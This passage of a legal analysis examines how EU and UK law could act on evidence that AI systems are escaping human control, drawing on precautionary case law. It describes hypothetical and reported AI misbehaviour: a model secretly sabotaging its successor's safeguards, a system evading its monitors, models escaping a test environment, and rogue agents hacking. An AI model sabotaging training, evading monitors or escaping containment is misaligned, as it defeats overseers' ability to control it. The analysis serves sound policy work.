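Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions, provided they do not pass them on. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

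Article 94 adds rights for providers, taken from the EU's general law on product inspections. The Commission must give its reasons for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. If the danger is urgent, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

The Commission's draft implementing regulation, published in March, allowed interim measures in urgent cases, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted. The adopted text keeps them, and under Article 5(3) the Commission can order them before it opens formal proceedings. Interim measures require prima facie evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The adopted text also extends the minimum time for replying to preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

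An interim order can prevent a model from being made available on the market. It needs less evidence than a final finding, and the AI Act sets no time limit on it, whereas emergency regulations in the UK have a 30-day limit. Having to show a breach may also be less of an obstacle than it seems, because providers must reduce systemic risks, and evidence that a model on sale is dangerous and poorly protected will often also be evidence of a breach.

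A provider would have a good argument against such an order, because Article 93 does not mention interim measures and the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed procedures, not to give itself new powers. The Commission could answer with *Camera Care* (1980), another competition case, in which the Court of Justice found that the Commission could order interim measures although no legislation expressly said so. It could add that the order only brings forward a restriction that Article 93 already allows. Until a court decides, the Commission would take a legal risk by relying on the interim power alone.

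### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents on 31 July, two days before its powers began (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

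The formal requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, thought misleading. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some of the questions concerned security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

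OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions to the latest requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The Commission has also said that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required on an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library, as Soares reported. This suggests that the Commission already thinks the duty to report incidents can apply to tests. It has not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92, a request for measures or a fine, so nobody has yet had reason to challenge that view in court.

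### Doubts about the AI Office's capacity

Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had given a slightly higher figure for the AI safety unit, more than 40 of the AI Office's 140-plus staff (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

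That target would be reasonable if AI progressed steadily, but it poorly suits a danger that might arrive in 2027. A small team can read documents and send questions to many companies, but evaluating even one advanced model takes much longer, and the team would have to start again when the company released the next one. If AI speeds up AI research, the companies' evaluation workload will grow with it, while the Commission still has to recruit through its normal procedures.

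The Commission can appoint outside experts, and it can choose members of the scientific panel without a further selection procedure. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. But the implementing regulation requires it to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluation from bias, but many people who know how to test the most advanced models have recently worked for the companies that build them.

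## How EU courts judge precautionary measures taken on uncertain evidence

The EU courts have not yet ruled on the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so nobody knows how much evidence they will require to support a "serious and substantiated concern". But they have ruled for decades on bans on medicines, pesticides and feed additives whose dangers scientists disputed. Those judgments combine proportionality, which limits what an EU institution may do, with the precautionary principle, which lets it act before anyone has fully proved that a risk exists or how large it is.

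### Proportionality in EU law

The European Court of Justice set out the standard wording of the proportionality test in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. A measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several appropriate measures exist, the institution must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. The UK's four-question test has largely the same requirements.

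Two texts place the principle of proportionality above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union bars EU action that exceeds what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. Article 52(1) of the Charter allows a limit on rights only if it has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, is necessary, and genuinely serves the general interest or protects other people's rights. A provider whose model the Commission withdrew would probably rely on the Charter's freedom to conduct a business and its right to property.

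Judges do not always apply the test strictly. In *Fedesa*, the Court held that the legislature had to make political choices about agriculture, so judges would annul a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. The existence of a slightly better alternative is not enough. EU courts give institutions similar discretion to assess complex scientific facts. They are stricter when a measure seriously interferes with personal rights, as in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), where the Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecommunications companies store data on almost everyone's calls and messages.

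An order against an AI model would fall between these cases. Its technical judgements would favour a light review, but the Commission would be enforcing legislators' conditions against a single company, which would favour a stricter one. Judges decide for themselves what such conditions mean. They would probably defer to the Commission on what an experiment shows about loss of control, but not on whether Article 93 requires an evaluation before the order.

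### The antibiotic in the Pfizer case

For more than thirty years, farmers added small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make animals grow faster on less food. Pfizer made the world's entire supply at a factory in Belgium. Doctors did not give virginiamycin to people, but they used related antibiotics, which might become the last resort against some dangerous hospital infections. Scientists feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass this resistance to bacteria in people, and that the related antibiotics would then stop working.

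Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed in January 1998, and the Commission asked its scientific committee on animal nutrition for advice. In July the committee replied that it shared the general concern but the Danish data did not justify the ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people, and was firmly convinced that no harm would occur in the time needed to collect them. In December the Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives.

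The Council had some evidence for most steps of the feared process, although all of it was open to criticism.

| Step | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant bacteria reach people | A Danish study found them in 22% of pork products and 54% of poultry products | The bacteria live almost everywhere, so they may not have come from the animals |
| They settle in the human gut | A Dutch farmer and one of his turkeys carried the same resistant strain | It was a single case, and the farmer may have infected the turkey |
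| They pass on their resistance | A resistance gene moved between bacteria in a laboratory, and later in live rats | The strains were almost identical, which made transfer easier, and the rats lacked normal gut bacteria |
| A patient's treatment fails | None | Pfizer said there was no known case in thirty years |

Pfizer argued that the institutions should have waited for better studies. But experts on both sides agreed that it was practically impossible to trace where these bacteria had come from, so more research might never have produced the proof Pfizer wanted.

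In *Pfizer Animal Health vs Consejo de la Union Europea* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that an institution may act before science has established that a risk is real or serious, but may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on scientifically unverified conjecture (English text quoted by Segnana, 2002, in *The Precautionary Principle*). The institution also cannot insist on zero risk. It decides how much risk society should accept, and then needs enough scientific evidence to conclude that the product exceeds that level.

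The judges also said that the committee's opinion was not binding, because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks are acceptable. However, an institution that rejects its own experts' advice must give specific reasons that are at least as scientifically rigorous as the advice. If the AI Act's scientific panel advised that a model was safe enough, the Commission could still act against the model, but a general appeal to caution would not be enough.

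The court rejected all of Pfizer's arguments on proportionality. It accepted that waiting was dangerous because antibiotic resistance was spreading faster, new antibiotics were appearing more slowly, and resistance is virtually irreversible. Pfizer had not shown that closer veterinary control or a gradual phase-out would work. The ban hurt the company badly, but farmers could raise animals without virginiamycin, and most could switch to another permitted antibiotic. The Council had also allowed a six-month transition and ordered a review by the end of 2000.

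Another of Pfizer's arguments resembles one that an AI provider might use. The company objected that Europeans could still eat imported meat from animals fed virginiamycin. The court replied that imports were a separate, smaller risk (meat imports equalled 2.3% of EU production), and that the institutions could deal with European farms first.

Pfizer also complained that the Council had left comparable products on the market. The court found that the products were not comparable, and added that even a wrongful failure to ban them would not make the ban on virginiamycin unlawful. The Treasury lost the Bank Mellat case partly because it had singled out one bank, but a challenge on that ground would be harder to win in the EU courts.

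### How much certainty the Bayer case requires

In 2013 the Commission restricted three insecticides, two of them made by Bayer, to protect bees. The European Food Safety Authority had found high risks from some uses and many gaps in the data. Bayer argued that the Commission should have waited for a fuller assessment based on new testing guidance.

In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that the Commission did not need an exhaustive assessment and did not have to wait for studies already under way, because the precautionary principle exists for situations of scientific uncertainty. The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the conditions for approval. The producer then had to show that they did.

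The Commission could also act without knowing exactly where the danger began. Both sides accepted that deaths of individual bees were linked to the risk to a colony, but nobody knew how many deaths a colony could survive. A regulator might similarly argue that more capable AI systems are harder to control, even if nobody knows at what point people would lose control. Unlike the parties in the bee case, however, AI experts still disagree about the underlying link.

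The argument about sprays shows how the judges distinguish an uncertain risk from a hypothetical one. The food safety authority had assessed treated seeds and granules, but not spraying on leaves. The Commission proposed two ways that sprays might poison bees. The first was that the insecticide moved down through the plant from the leaves, but the studies on this were too weak for the Commission to rely on. The second was that spray fell on the soil, the roots absorbed it and it spread through the plant. The judges accepted the second because it made spraying similar to the uses the authority had already assessed. A proposed mechanism is therefore more persuasive if it links an unstudied danger to one that has already been assessed.

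The court took a similar approach to another antibiotic banned in 1998. The Council had not asked the scientific committee about the drug, but could rely on what was known about the drug's class, according to a court press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

The Commission sometimes loses such cases. In 2000 it ordered the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants based on the same medical data as in 1996, when it had let them stay on the market. The Court of First Instance annulled the decisions because neither the data nor the Commission's view of acceptable risk had changed. By the same reasoning, if the AI Office had accepted a provider's safeguards, it would need new evidence, or at least a reasoned change in the risk it was willing to accept, to order a withdrawal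 later.

### Whether these cases apply to the AI Act

The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment, but the courts also apply it to laws that protect health. The AI Act aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which is a good argument for extending the principle to it.

The Act's wording supports this argument, because a "substantiated concern" is close in meaning to a reasonable doubt based on "solid and convincing evidence". If a "substantiated concern" required proof of the harm itself, the Commission could hardly rely on it to address loss of control until control had been lost. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle and agree that they should consider research trends when identifying systemic risks.

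The opposing argument is that a general principle cannot lower the specific threshold legislators wrote into Article 93. The pesticide law has an ordinary review procedure, which the Commission used against Bayer's products, and a separate emergency procedure that applies only where it is "clear" that a substance is likely to pose a serious risk. The first judgment on the insecticides, in 2018, also relied on the fact that the approval rules concerning bees had become considerably stricter, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

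Producers also need approval before they can sell pesticides and feed additives, so it is reasonable to require them to remove doubts about safety. AI models need no such approval. The products in the earlier cases had a known route to harm, since insecticides kill insects and scientists had seen resistance genes move between bacteria. Experts disagree about whether such a route exists for loss of control over AI.

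The merger case *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) strengthens this objection. The Commission had blocked a takeover because it predicted that the merged company would use its power over carton packaging to dominate the market for machines that make plastic bottles. The Court of Justice agreed with the lower court that the evidence was inadequate. It said that the quality of evidence is especially important when a prediction depends on a long and uncertain chain of cause and effect. Many forecasts about AI depend on such chains. But a mistaken merger decision does not endanger anyone's life, so courts might accept weaker evidence when the predicted harm is much worse.

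*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) shows why the phrase can be read both ways. It argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty part of the law instead of resolving it, turning systemic risk into a flexible yet uncertain category. That flexibility leaves room for precaution, but it also makes the word "substantiated" more important as a limit on the Commission.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality, mainly through graded rules for different uses of AI. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* treats proportionality as binding even when regulators only want a general-purpose model tested. On that view, a provider could object to an excessive evaluation long before the Commission considered withdrawing the model.

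The two arguments can be reconciled. The older cases are a good guide to what kind of evidence can substantiate a concern, including incomplete studies and artificial experiments, but not to who must prove what, because the approval rules determined that. The Commission could therefore rely on imperfect evidence under Article 93, but it could not simply raise a doubt and leave the provider to disprove it.

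### A forecast without an observed injury

Suppose scientists warn the Commission about an AI model, X. The length of the tasks it can complete has doubled every few months, and its developer now uses X to help train its successor. The scientists think X could secretly weaken the safeguards on the successor, which might then escape human control. Nobody has seen a model cause harm in this way.

The Commission would not lose merely because no one had been injured, since it had no infected patient in the Pfizer case either. But the trend supports only one step of the forecast, that the successor will be more capable. For the other steps, the scientists have a plausible argument but no observations. On the precautionary reading, an order against X would probably fail because it would rest on a hypothetical risk. On the stricter reading it would also fail, and the Commission would lack the evaluation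 that Article 93 requires for mitigation measures. It could still use the forecast as a reason to evaluate X.

The two readings could give different results for one experiment. Suppose evaluators ask X to train a small model, and X secretly weakens that model's safeguards in 12 of 100 trials. Like the rat study, the experiment shows that a disputed step can happen, but it shows this only under artificial conditions. The company's records connect the experiment to the real danger because they show that X does the same training work on its real successor.

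This would probably be enough to justify mitigation measures on the precautionary reading. On the stricter one, the provider could reply that sabotaging a small model does not prove that X could sabotage a large one unnoticed. Under Pfizer and Bayer, the Commission would have the better case as long as it answered the provider's scientific objections in detail.

The trend would then become more useful as a reason not to wait. The faster spread of resistance was such a reason in the Pfizer case, but only because the court had also found enough evidence linking resistance in animals to resistance in people.

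### Why a withdrawal needs more support than mitigation

Given the results of that experiment, the Commission might ask the provider to have independent reviewers check all the training code that X writes, or to withdraw X from the EU market.

| Question | Independent code checks | Withdrawal from the EU market |
|---|---|---|
| Does it serve the aim? | Yes, if reviewers can detect the sabotage | Barely, because the provider can still use X to build its successor |
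| Would a milder measure work? | Perhaps the provider's own checks, if they are reliable | Perhaps the independent checks |
| Are the disadvantages excessive? | Probably not: research slows down and costs more | Possibly: the provider loses sales, and businesses and hospitals lose a tool they rely on |

The same evidence of danger could therefore justify the checks but not the withdrawal. To defend the withdrawal, the Commission would also need evidence that the checks would fail and that the danger came from people in the EU being able to use X.

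That evidence could exist for a different danger. If X gave users detailed help with making a pathogen, and they could easily get round its safeguards, withdrawing it would clearly serve the measure's aim. The Bayer case suggests how the Commission could show that a milder measure would fail. The Commission had banned all amateur use of the insecticides because nobody could check whether amateurs followed the instructions. In a survey, 34% of people said they read the labels on such products only sometimes or never. The judges upheld the ban although neither side had shown how common misuse was.

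Irreversible harm would also strengthen the case for withdrawal, but the timing depends on how the provider supplies the model. If X runs only on the provider's own computers, the Commission can try mitigation first and have access cut off later, but it has to act before publication if the provider plans to let anyone download X.

The Commission could reduce the burden of a withdrawal by setting a date for a new test and giving hospitals time to switch models. But courts should not assume that a measure called "provisional" will later be lifted or relaxed. Virginiamycin never returned to European feed, and the EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. It also tightened the restrictions on Bayer's insecticides in 2018.

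A provider could ask the courts to suspend a withdrawal until they had decided the case, but Pfizer's request for a suspension failed. On 30 June 1999, the last day of the transition period, the president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused to suspend the ban, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health. The final judgment came more than three years later. A withdrawn AI model would be obsolete by then, so its provider might never sell it in Europe again even after winning the case.

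## The same evidence under each of the three laws

No court has applied any of the three laws to accelerating AI progress, so the results for the evidence files are interpretations of the legal tests, and a judge could disagree with any of them. File A contains public trend data. File B adds a laboratory's confidential records and an evaluation that cannot rule out loss of control. File C adds evidence of a disruption outside the laboratory.

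The files do not give the laboratory's location, and unless one is assumed, the results would depend mostly on geography. Suppose the laboratory is the developer in Wales. It runs its new system, its strongest, in Wales. It already sells an earlier model in the EU and plans to sell the new one there next year. In File C, the new system has escaped and disrupted services in both Britain and the EU.

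### Emergency regulations

Ministers probably could not make emergency regulations on File A alone. An uncontrolled AI system could plausibly disrupt energy supplies or health services, so the kind of harm qualifies. Necessity is probably met too, since no existing law clearly lets ministers halt a training run. But File A does not point to a particular situation that threatens such damage. The urgency test fails as well, because the trend gives no reason to deny Parliament another week.

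The government's description of AI risk would make urgency harder to argue. An MP asked in February whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of major risks, would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, the government's term for continuing rather than sudden problems. A developer's lawyers would quote that label, though it does not bind a court.

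The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has since received something close to File A. De Zoete and Burnikell, directors of the government body that tests advanced models, sent him *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they said that AI self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

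*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out the response, which included a new Cabinet committee, a proposed G20 agreement and a request that AI companies be transparent. None of this needs emergency powers. An assessment like the institute's would help ministers show that a threat exists, particularly as the institute tests models before their release. But it would do little to show urgency, because the conclusion Burnham quoted gives no date. Ministers would have a much stronger case if government tests suggested that a particular training run, due to start within days, could produce a system its developer could not control.

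One could argue from File B that an emergency exists. The system is already running and does most of the laboratory's research, so, on the situation reading, an emergency may be occurring now. Ministers would have a positive reason to think the system dangerous if it had evaded its monitors in some trials, but not if the tests had only been too easy.

File B probably meets the necessity test, though less clearly for some orders than for others. Ministers might not need emergency regulations to stop the laboratory from sending the system abroad. NEPIC, in *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, notes that the Export Control Act 2002 gives the UK powers similar to those American officials used against Anthropic. But those powers would not let ministers inspect the system or stop the laboratory from using it in Wales.

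Urgency remains doubtful, because the laboratory has presumably worked this way for some time. The strongest lawful measure would probably be an order requiring the laboratory to let government scientists test the system, perhaps with a pause of about ten days during the tests. Even that could be challenged. If the laboratory planned to put the system in charge of training its successor on Monday and refused to wait, the need for a pause would be urgent, and ministers would probably defeat a challenge.

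In File C, an emergency has occurred if the disruption affected something on the Act's list and was serious enough. In 2004 the government told peers that an attack on benefit records could become an emergency if it stopped payments. In late November, a real cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and the Prime Minister's Office said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of all departments' cyber defences, so the government apparently saw no need for Part 2.

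If the disruption in File C was wide enough, ministers could probably shut down the computers running the system for up to 30 days and stop the developer from training it further. They would struggle to justify banning all large training runs, because one company's failure to contain its system is weak evidence about its competitors. The case for a shutdown would also fail if investigators found that the system had escaped through one badly configured network connection, which the developer had since closed, because new law would no longer be urgently needed even though an emergency had occurred.

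### Derogation from the Convention

Article 15 gives ministers almost no power on the evidence in File A. Loss of control could be grave enough in principle, even on Lord Hoffmann's strict view in the Belmarsh case. But the danger is not yet actual or imminent, and nothing in the file shows that ordinary restrictions would be inadequate. That might change if engineers were about to start a system that government tests had found uncontrollable, and no ordinary law could stop them in time.

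The government would have a better argument on imminence for AI-powered cyberattacks, because the tools already exist and an attack, like a terrorist attack, could come without warning. The Straits Times reported that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, wants Britain to be ready for an AI-powered cyberattack on critical infrastructure within two years. The government would still have to show that the attack threatened the organised life of the country.

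In File B, imminence is doubtful but not ruled out. A system that already escapes its operators' control could do harm at any time, but the evaluation did not establish that this system escapes control. Even if a court accepted that an emergency existed, the government would probably fail to show that detention was strictly required, because an order against the computers, or a curfew on a few engineers, would be milder and more useful. The strongest lawful measure is therefore an ordinary restriction that needs no derogation. Detention would be arguable only for someone who had memorised a dangerous method and could evade a travel ban.

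The danger in File C is actual, since services have failed, but it may not threaten the life of the nation. Armenia failed to convince the European Court of Human Rights that it had faced such a threat, although ten people had died in one day, so a few days without some online services would fall well short. Even if the disruption were grave enough, detaining the developer's staff would do little to stop a system that no longer depended on them. Ministers could probably derogate if power, hospitals and payments were failing across the country and the system was still spreading, but they would still have to show why they needed to detain anyone.

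### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The Commission can use File A straight away to ask providers how much of their research is done by AI. The scientific panel could not issue an alert without linking the trend to a particular model. It is doubtful that the Commission could justify an evaluation, because it would have to explain what it hoped to learn from testing that it could not learn by asking. File A does not justify requiring mitigation or withdrawal.

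The Commission could justify an evaluation if a provider admitted in its answer that a model on sale in the EU was writing most of its successor's training code, and that nobody had tested the model for sabotage.

The evidence in File B is good enough to justify an evaluation, and the main doubt is whether the AI Act covers the system. The developer plans to sell it in the EU, so the duties to notify the Commission and assess risks probably apply already. It is less certain that the Commission can also demand access before the system reaches the market. The Commission cannot yet request mitigation measures, because Article 93 requires an evaluation under the Act. The evaluation in File B was not done under the Act, and it did not establish a danger anyway. If the AI Office ran its own tests and found that the system repeatedly weakened the safeguards of models it trained, the Commission could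 probably request measures such as independent checks of the code.

File C is enough for the panel to issue an alert, and it makes the grounds for an evaluation hard to dispute. It may also contain prima facie evidence of a breach if the developer had not properly secured the system. But an interim order against making the system available in the EU would achieve little, since the developer was not selling it there. The strongest measure would probably be mitigation after a quick evaluation, such as cutting the system's internet access. The developer could still dispute whether the Act covers the system, but that argument would be much weaker if the system were a later version of the model already on sale. In that case, the Commission might also be able to restrict the model on sale.

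| Evidence | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Convention, Article 15 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| File A: public trend data | **No measure.** Kind of harm and necessity probably met; emergency doubtful at best; urgency fails | **No derogation.** Gravity possible; imminence and need for exceptional measures fail | **Information requests.** Evaluation doubtful; alert, mitigation and withdrawal fail |
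| File B: adds confidential records and an inconclusive evaluation | **Access for government testers, perhaps a ten-day pause.** Necessity probably met; emergency and urgency doubtful | **No derogation.** Imminence doubtful; strict necessity fails | **Evaluation.** Evidence sufficient; coverage of the system doubtful; mitigation fails for now |
| File C: adds disruption outside the laboratory | **Shutdown of the system for up to 30 days.** Emergency met if the disruption was wide; urgency met if it could recur | **Probably no derogation.** Danger actual; threat to the nation doubtful; strict necessity probably fails | **Mitigation after a quick evaluation.** Alert and evaluation met; coverage doubtful; withdrawal depends on a link to a model on sale |

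### Why the results differ

Under the AI Act, the Commission can start an investigation on evidence as weak as File A because it is a regulator checking compliance, just as a tax inspector can ask for a company's accounts without suspecting fraud. This low threshold does not make the Act the most precautionary of the three laws. The Commission needs much better evidence to change how a company runs its model, and by File C British ministers could probably do more than the Commission, and sooner.

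Part 2 has no equivalent of an information request. The triple lock applies to every order, however mild, so without an emergency ministers cannot use Part 2 even to make a laboratory answer a written request for information. The AI Act's requirements become stricter as the measure becomes more severe, whereas under Part 2 essentially only the proportionality requirement does.

*Preparing for AI emergencies*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of proposals by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, quotes the think tank's view that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". This is too strong for File C, where Part 2 would probably allow a shutdown if the disruption was serious and could recur. The criticism is fair for Files A and B, where ministers mainly need information and may have no power to demand it. The think tank's first objective is to ensure the government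 can get information about threats from the most advanced AI.

Urgency explains only part of the pattern. It is the hardest condition to meet in File B, but in File A ministers would probably fail before reaching it, because they could not identify the situation that threatened serious damage. A slow build-up would not defeat their case if they could point to a particular event that makes the need urgent.

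Ministers can stop a computer without derogating, and this explains the results for Article 15 more than its combination of a high threshold and deference to governments does. Article 15 does require the gravest threat, but courts defer to governments on only part of the assessment. In the Belmarsh case, the British government won on whether there was an emergency but lost on its response. Courts would also show some deference under the other two laws, to ministers who were reasonably satisfied that the triple lock was met and to the Commission's reading of complex scientific evidence.

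Evidence of acceleration makes little difference. Faster progress mainly affects how long an authority can safely wait once it has some other reason for concern. Ministers would still have an arguable case on File B without the laboratory's records, because the evaluation concerns control of a system that already exists. If they had the records but no evaluation, they would know that AI was doing most of the research but have no particular reason to think it was escaping control. File C adds almost nothing about acceleration, yet it changes the British answer more than anything in File B does.

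### When the company holds the evidence

Most of what distinguishes File B from File A can come only from the laboratory, which has an obvious interest in the result. In September, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's institute. In October, Narayan said the government had been working with the laboratories and the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to models. The institute was then testing the newest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This access is useful, but ministers have to renegotiate it, and a company under suspicion could end it.

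The case for a lower threshold is that a company should not be safer from official action because it keeps the evidence to itself. A careful laboratory that tests its system and records an awkward result creates File B, while a careless one that never runs the test leaves the authorities with File A. If the law allows action only on File B, companies have a reason not to test. Burges Salmon reports a related worry from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that safeguards resting on voluntary commitments are "imperfect and fragile".

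The main counterargument is that innocent companies also withhold evidence. They may want to protect trade secrets, or fear that sharing a model's weights would make them easier to steal. Broad inspection powers like those Smith criticised could also drive companies out of the British market, since a developer with few customers there might well prefer leaving to being inspected.

A lower threshold is much easier to defend for demanding information than for stopping work. The Commission can already fine a provider that refuses to give information, so it doesn't need to treat silence as proof of danger. Ministers have no such remedy under Part 2 until they have shown an emergency. A lower threshold is hardest to defend under Article 15, because a government that wants to detain people has to justify the detention and cannot rely on what a company might be hiding.

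Inspection would also be less intrusive if outsiders could verify a company's claims without seeing all its secrets. Narayan said the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help with this. A device that recorded how much computing power a training run used might show that a developer had paused, though not whether the system was safe. That would answer one objection to a narrow order, that nobody could check whether the developer had obeyed it.

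### When experts disagree

None of the three laws requires experts to agree. The House of Lords Library, Parliament's research service for peers, reports that they disagree about when, "if ever", loss of control of AI will become a significant risk. Nobody knows how quickly the relevant abilities will advance, or whether AI systems would use them.

*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) makes the strongest case for a lower threshold. Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim this figure is precise. He expects the basic disagreements to last until it is too late to change course, and wants a pause in AI development now. If he is right about the timing, a rule that required agreement would prevent action until it was too late.

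Alex Sobel's request in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) is more limited. A shutdown power based on "sufficient evidence" of coming trouble could allow action before any harm occurs, but it doesn't settle whether evidence is sufficient when half the experts reject it.

In 2004 Viscount Goschen argued that the likelihood of an event should count alongside its consequences, which supports a higher threshold. Some qualified person will nearly always predict a disaster, so if one such prediction were enough, the triple lock would rarely restrain ministers. Estimates of the risk from AI in general are also of little use in judging a particular order. AJ Bell reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years. Even if that estimate were exactly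 right, a 30-day halt at one data centre in Wales would remove very little of the risk.

Courts can handle expert disagreement better if they ask what the experts disagree about. Suppose all the experts accept that File B's system evaded its monitors in a test, but only some expect it to do the same in a real laboratory. A minister or regulator could reasonably side with the more worried experts after answering the others' objections. If the experts disagree about whether the test measured evasion at all, the government would do better to repeat the test, unless the system was about to gain some new power.

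Ministers would have to use advice like the institute's letter carefully. According to The Straits Times, the letter said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. None of the three laws requires developers to prove their systems safe before building them, the way pesticide makers must prove their products safe before selling them, and a lack of evidence that a system is safe does not by itself establish a threat. If the laws did require such proof, the letter's statement might be enough to stop a training run.

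The high uncertainty stated in the assessment should not count against it, because a court would have more reason to distrust an official assessment with no stated doubt about a system nobody had yet built.

### False alarms and late responses

An authority can err by stopping something harmless or by waiting too long to stop something dangerous. How sure it should be before acting depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless halt costs £200 million and acting too late costs £10 billion more than acting in time. A halt is then worthwhile, on average, if the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 2%. If acting too late costs only £1 billion more, the chance has to exceed about 17%.

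Irving's argument is powerful here because no payment or court order could make up for the catastrophe he has in mind. Waiting is also more dangerous when an incident moves quickly. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. If a system can copy itself to computers in several countries within an hour, a regulation made the next morning may be useless.

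Some people in the industry also support preparing early. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of the most advanced AI companies, said society might need "the option to buy time". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. They did not ask a single country to halt training, and they pointed to the competitive pressure on each country not to slow down alone. One comment published with the statement warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

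Frequent warnings strengthen the case for a higher threshold. If each warning has a 2% chance of being correct, 50 warnings would lead to about 49 needless halts and one that was needed. The needless halts would cost £9.8 billion, nearly as much as the £10 billion saved by not responding late to the real emergency. These figures exclude the loss of trust. A government that had needlessly closed a data centre a dozen times would find it hard to persuade Parliament the next time, even if that warning was correct.

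The British government leans towards this side on shutdowns. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes Part 2 as a "last resort" for the most serious emergencies. In September the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Its objection about systems abroad implies that responding late rather than early would add less damage, but it does not show that the danger is unlikely.

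Poorly targeted orders can also do more harm than intended. According to NEPIC, when the American authorities used export controls against Anthropic, the company could not separate users in the US from those elsewhere and had to cut off everyone. If British ministers restricted a widely used model, they might also cut off hospitals and small businesses that had nothing to do with the danger. Better preparation might have made the American order much less disruptive, whether or not it was justified.

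Lord Hoffmann's dissent in the Belmarsh case points to a harm that such figures leave out. A government that detains innocent people on a mistaken forecast damages the kind of society it means to protect, and compensation can only partly make up for the lost years. The case for a higher threshold for detention is therefore convincing, even if a late response would be very expensive.

Information requests and short pauses can be proportionate on evidence that would not support closing a laboratory for good, because they do less harm if they prove unnecessary. A developer that answers questions needlessly loses some time, and one that saves its half-trained model can resume ten days later. Under Part 2, however, ministers must first show an emergency. A minister with File A may therefore have no lawful way to use emergency regulations to ask questions, even with an excellent argument that asking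 would burden developers very little and could prevent a disaster.
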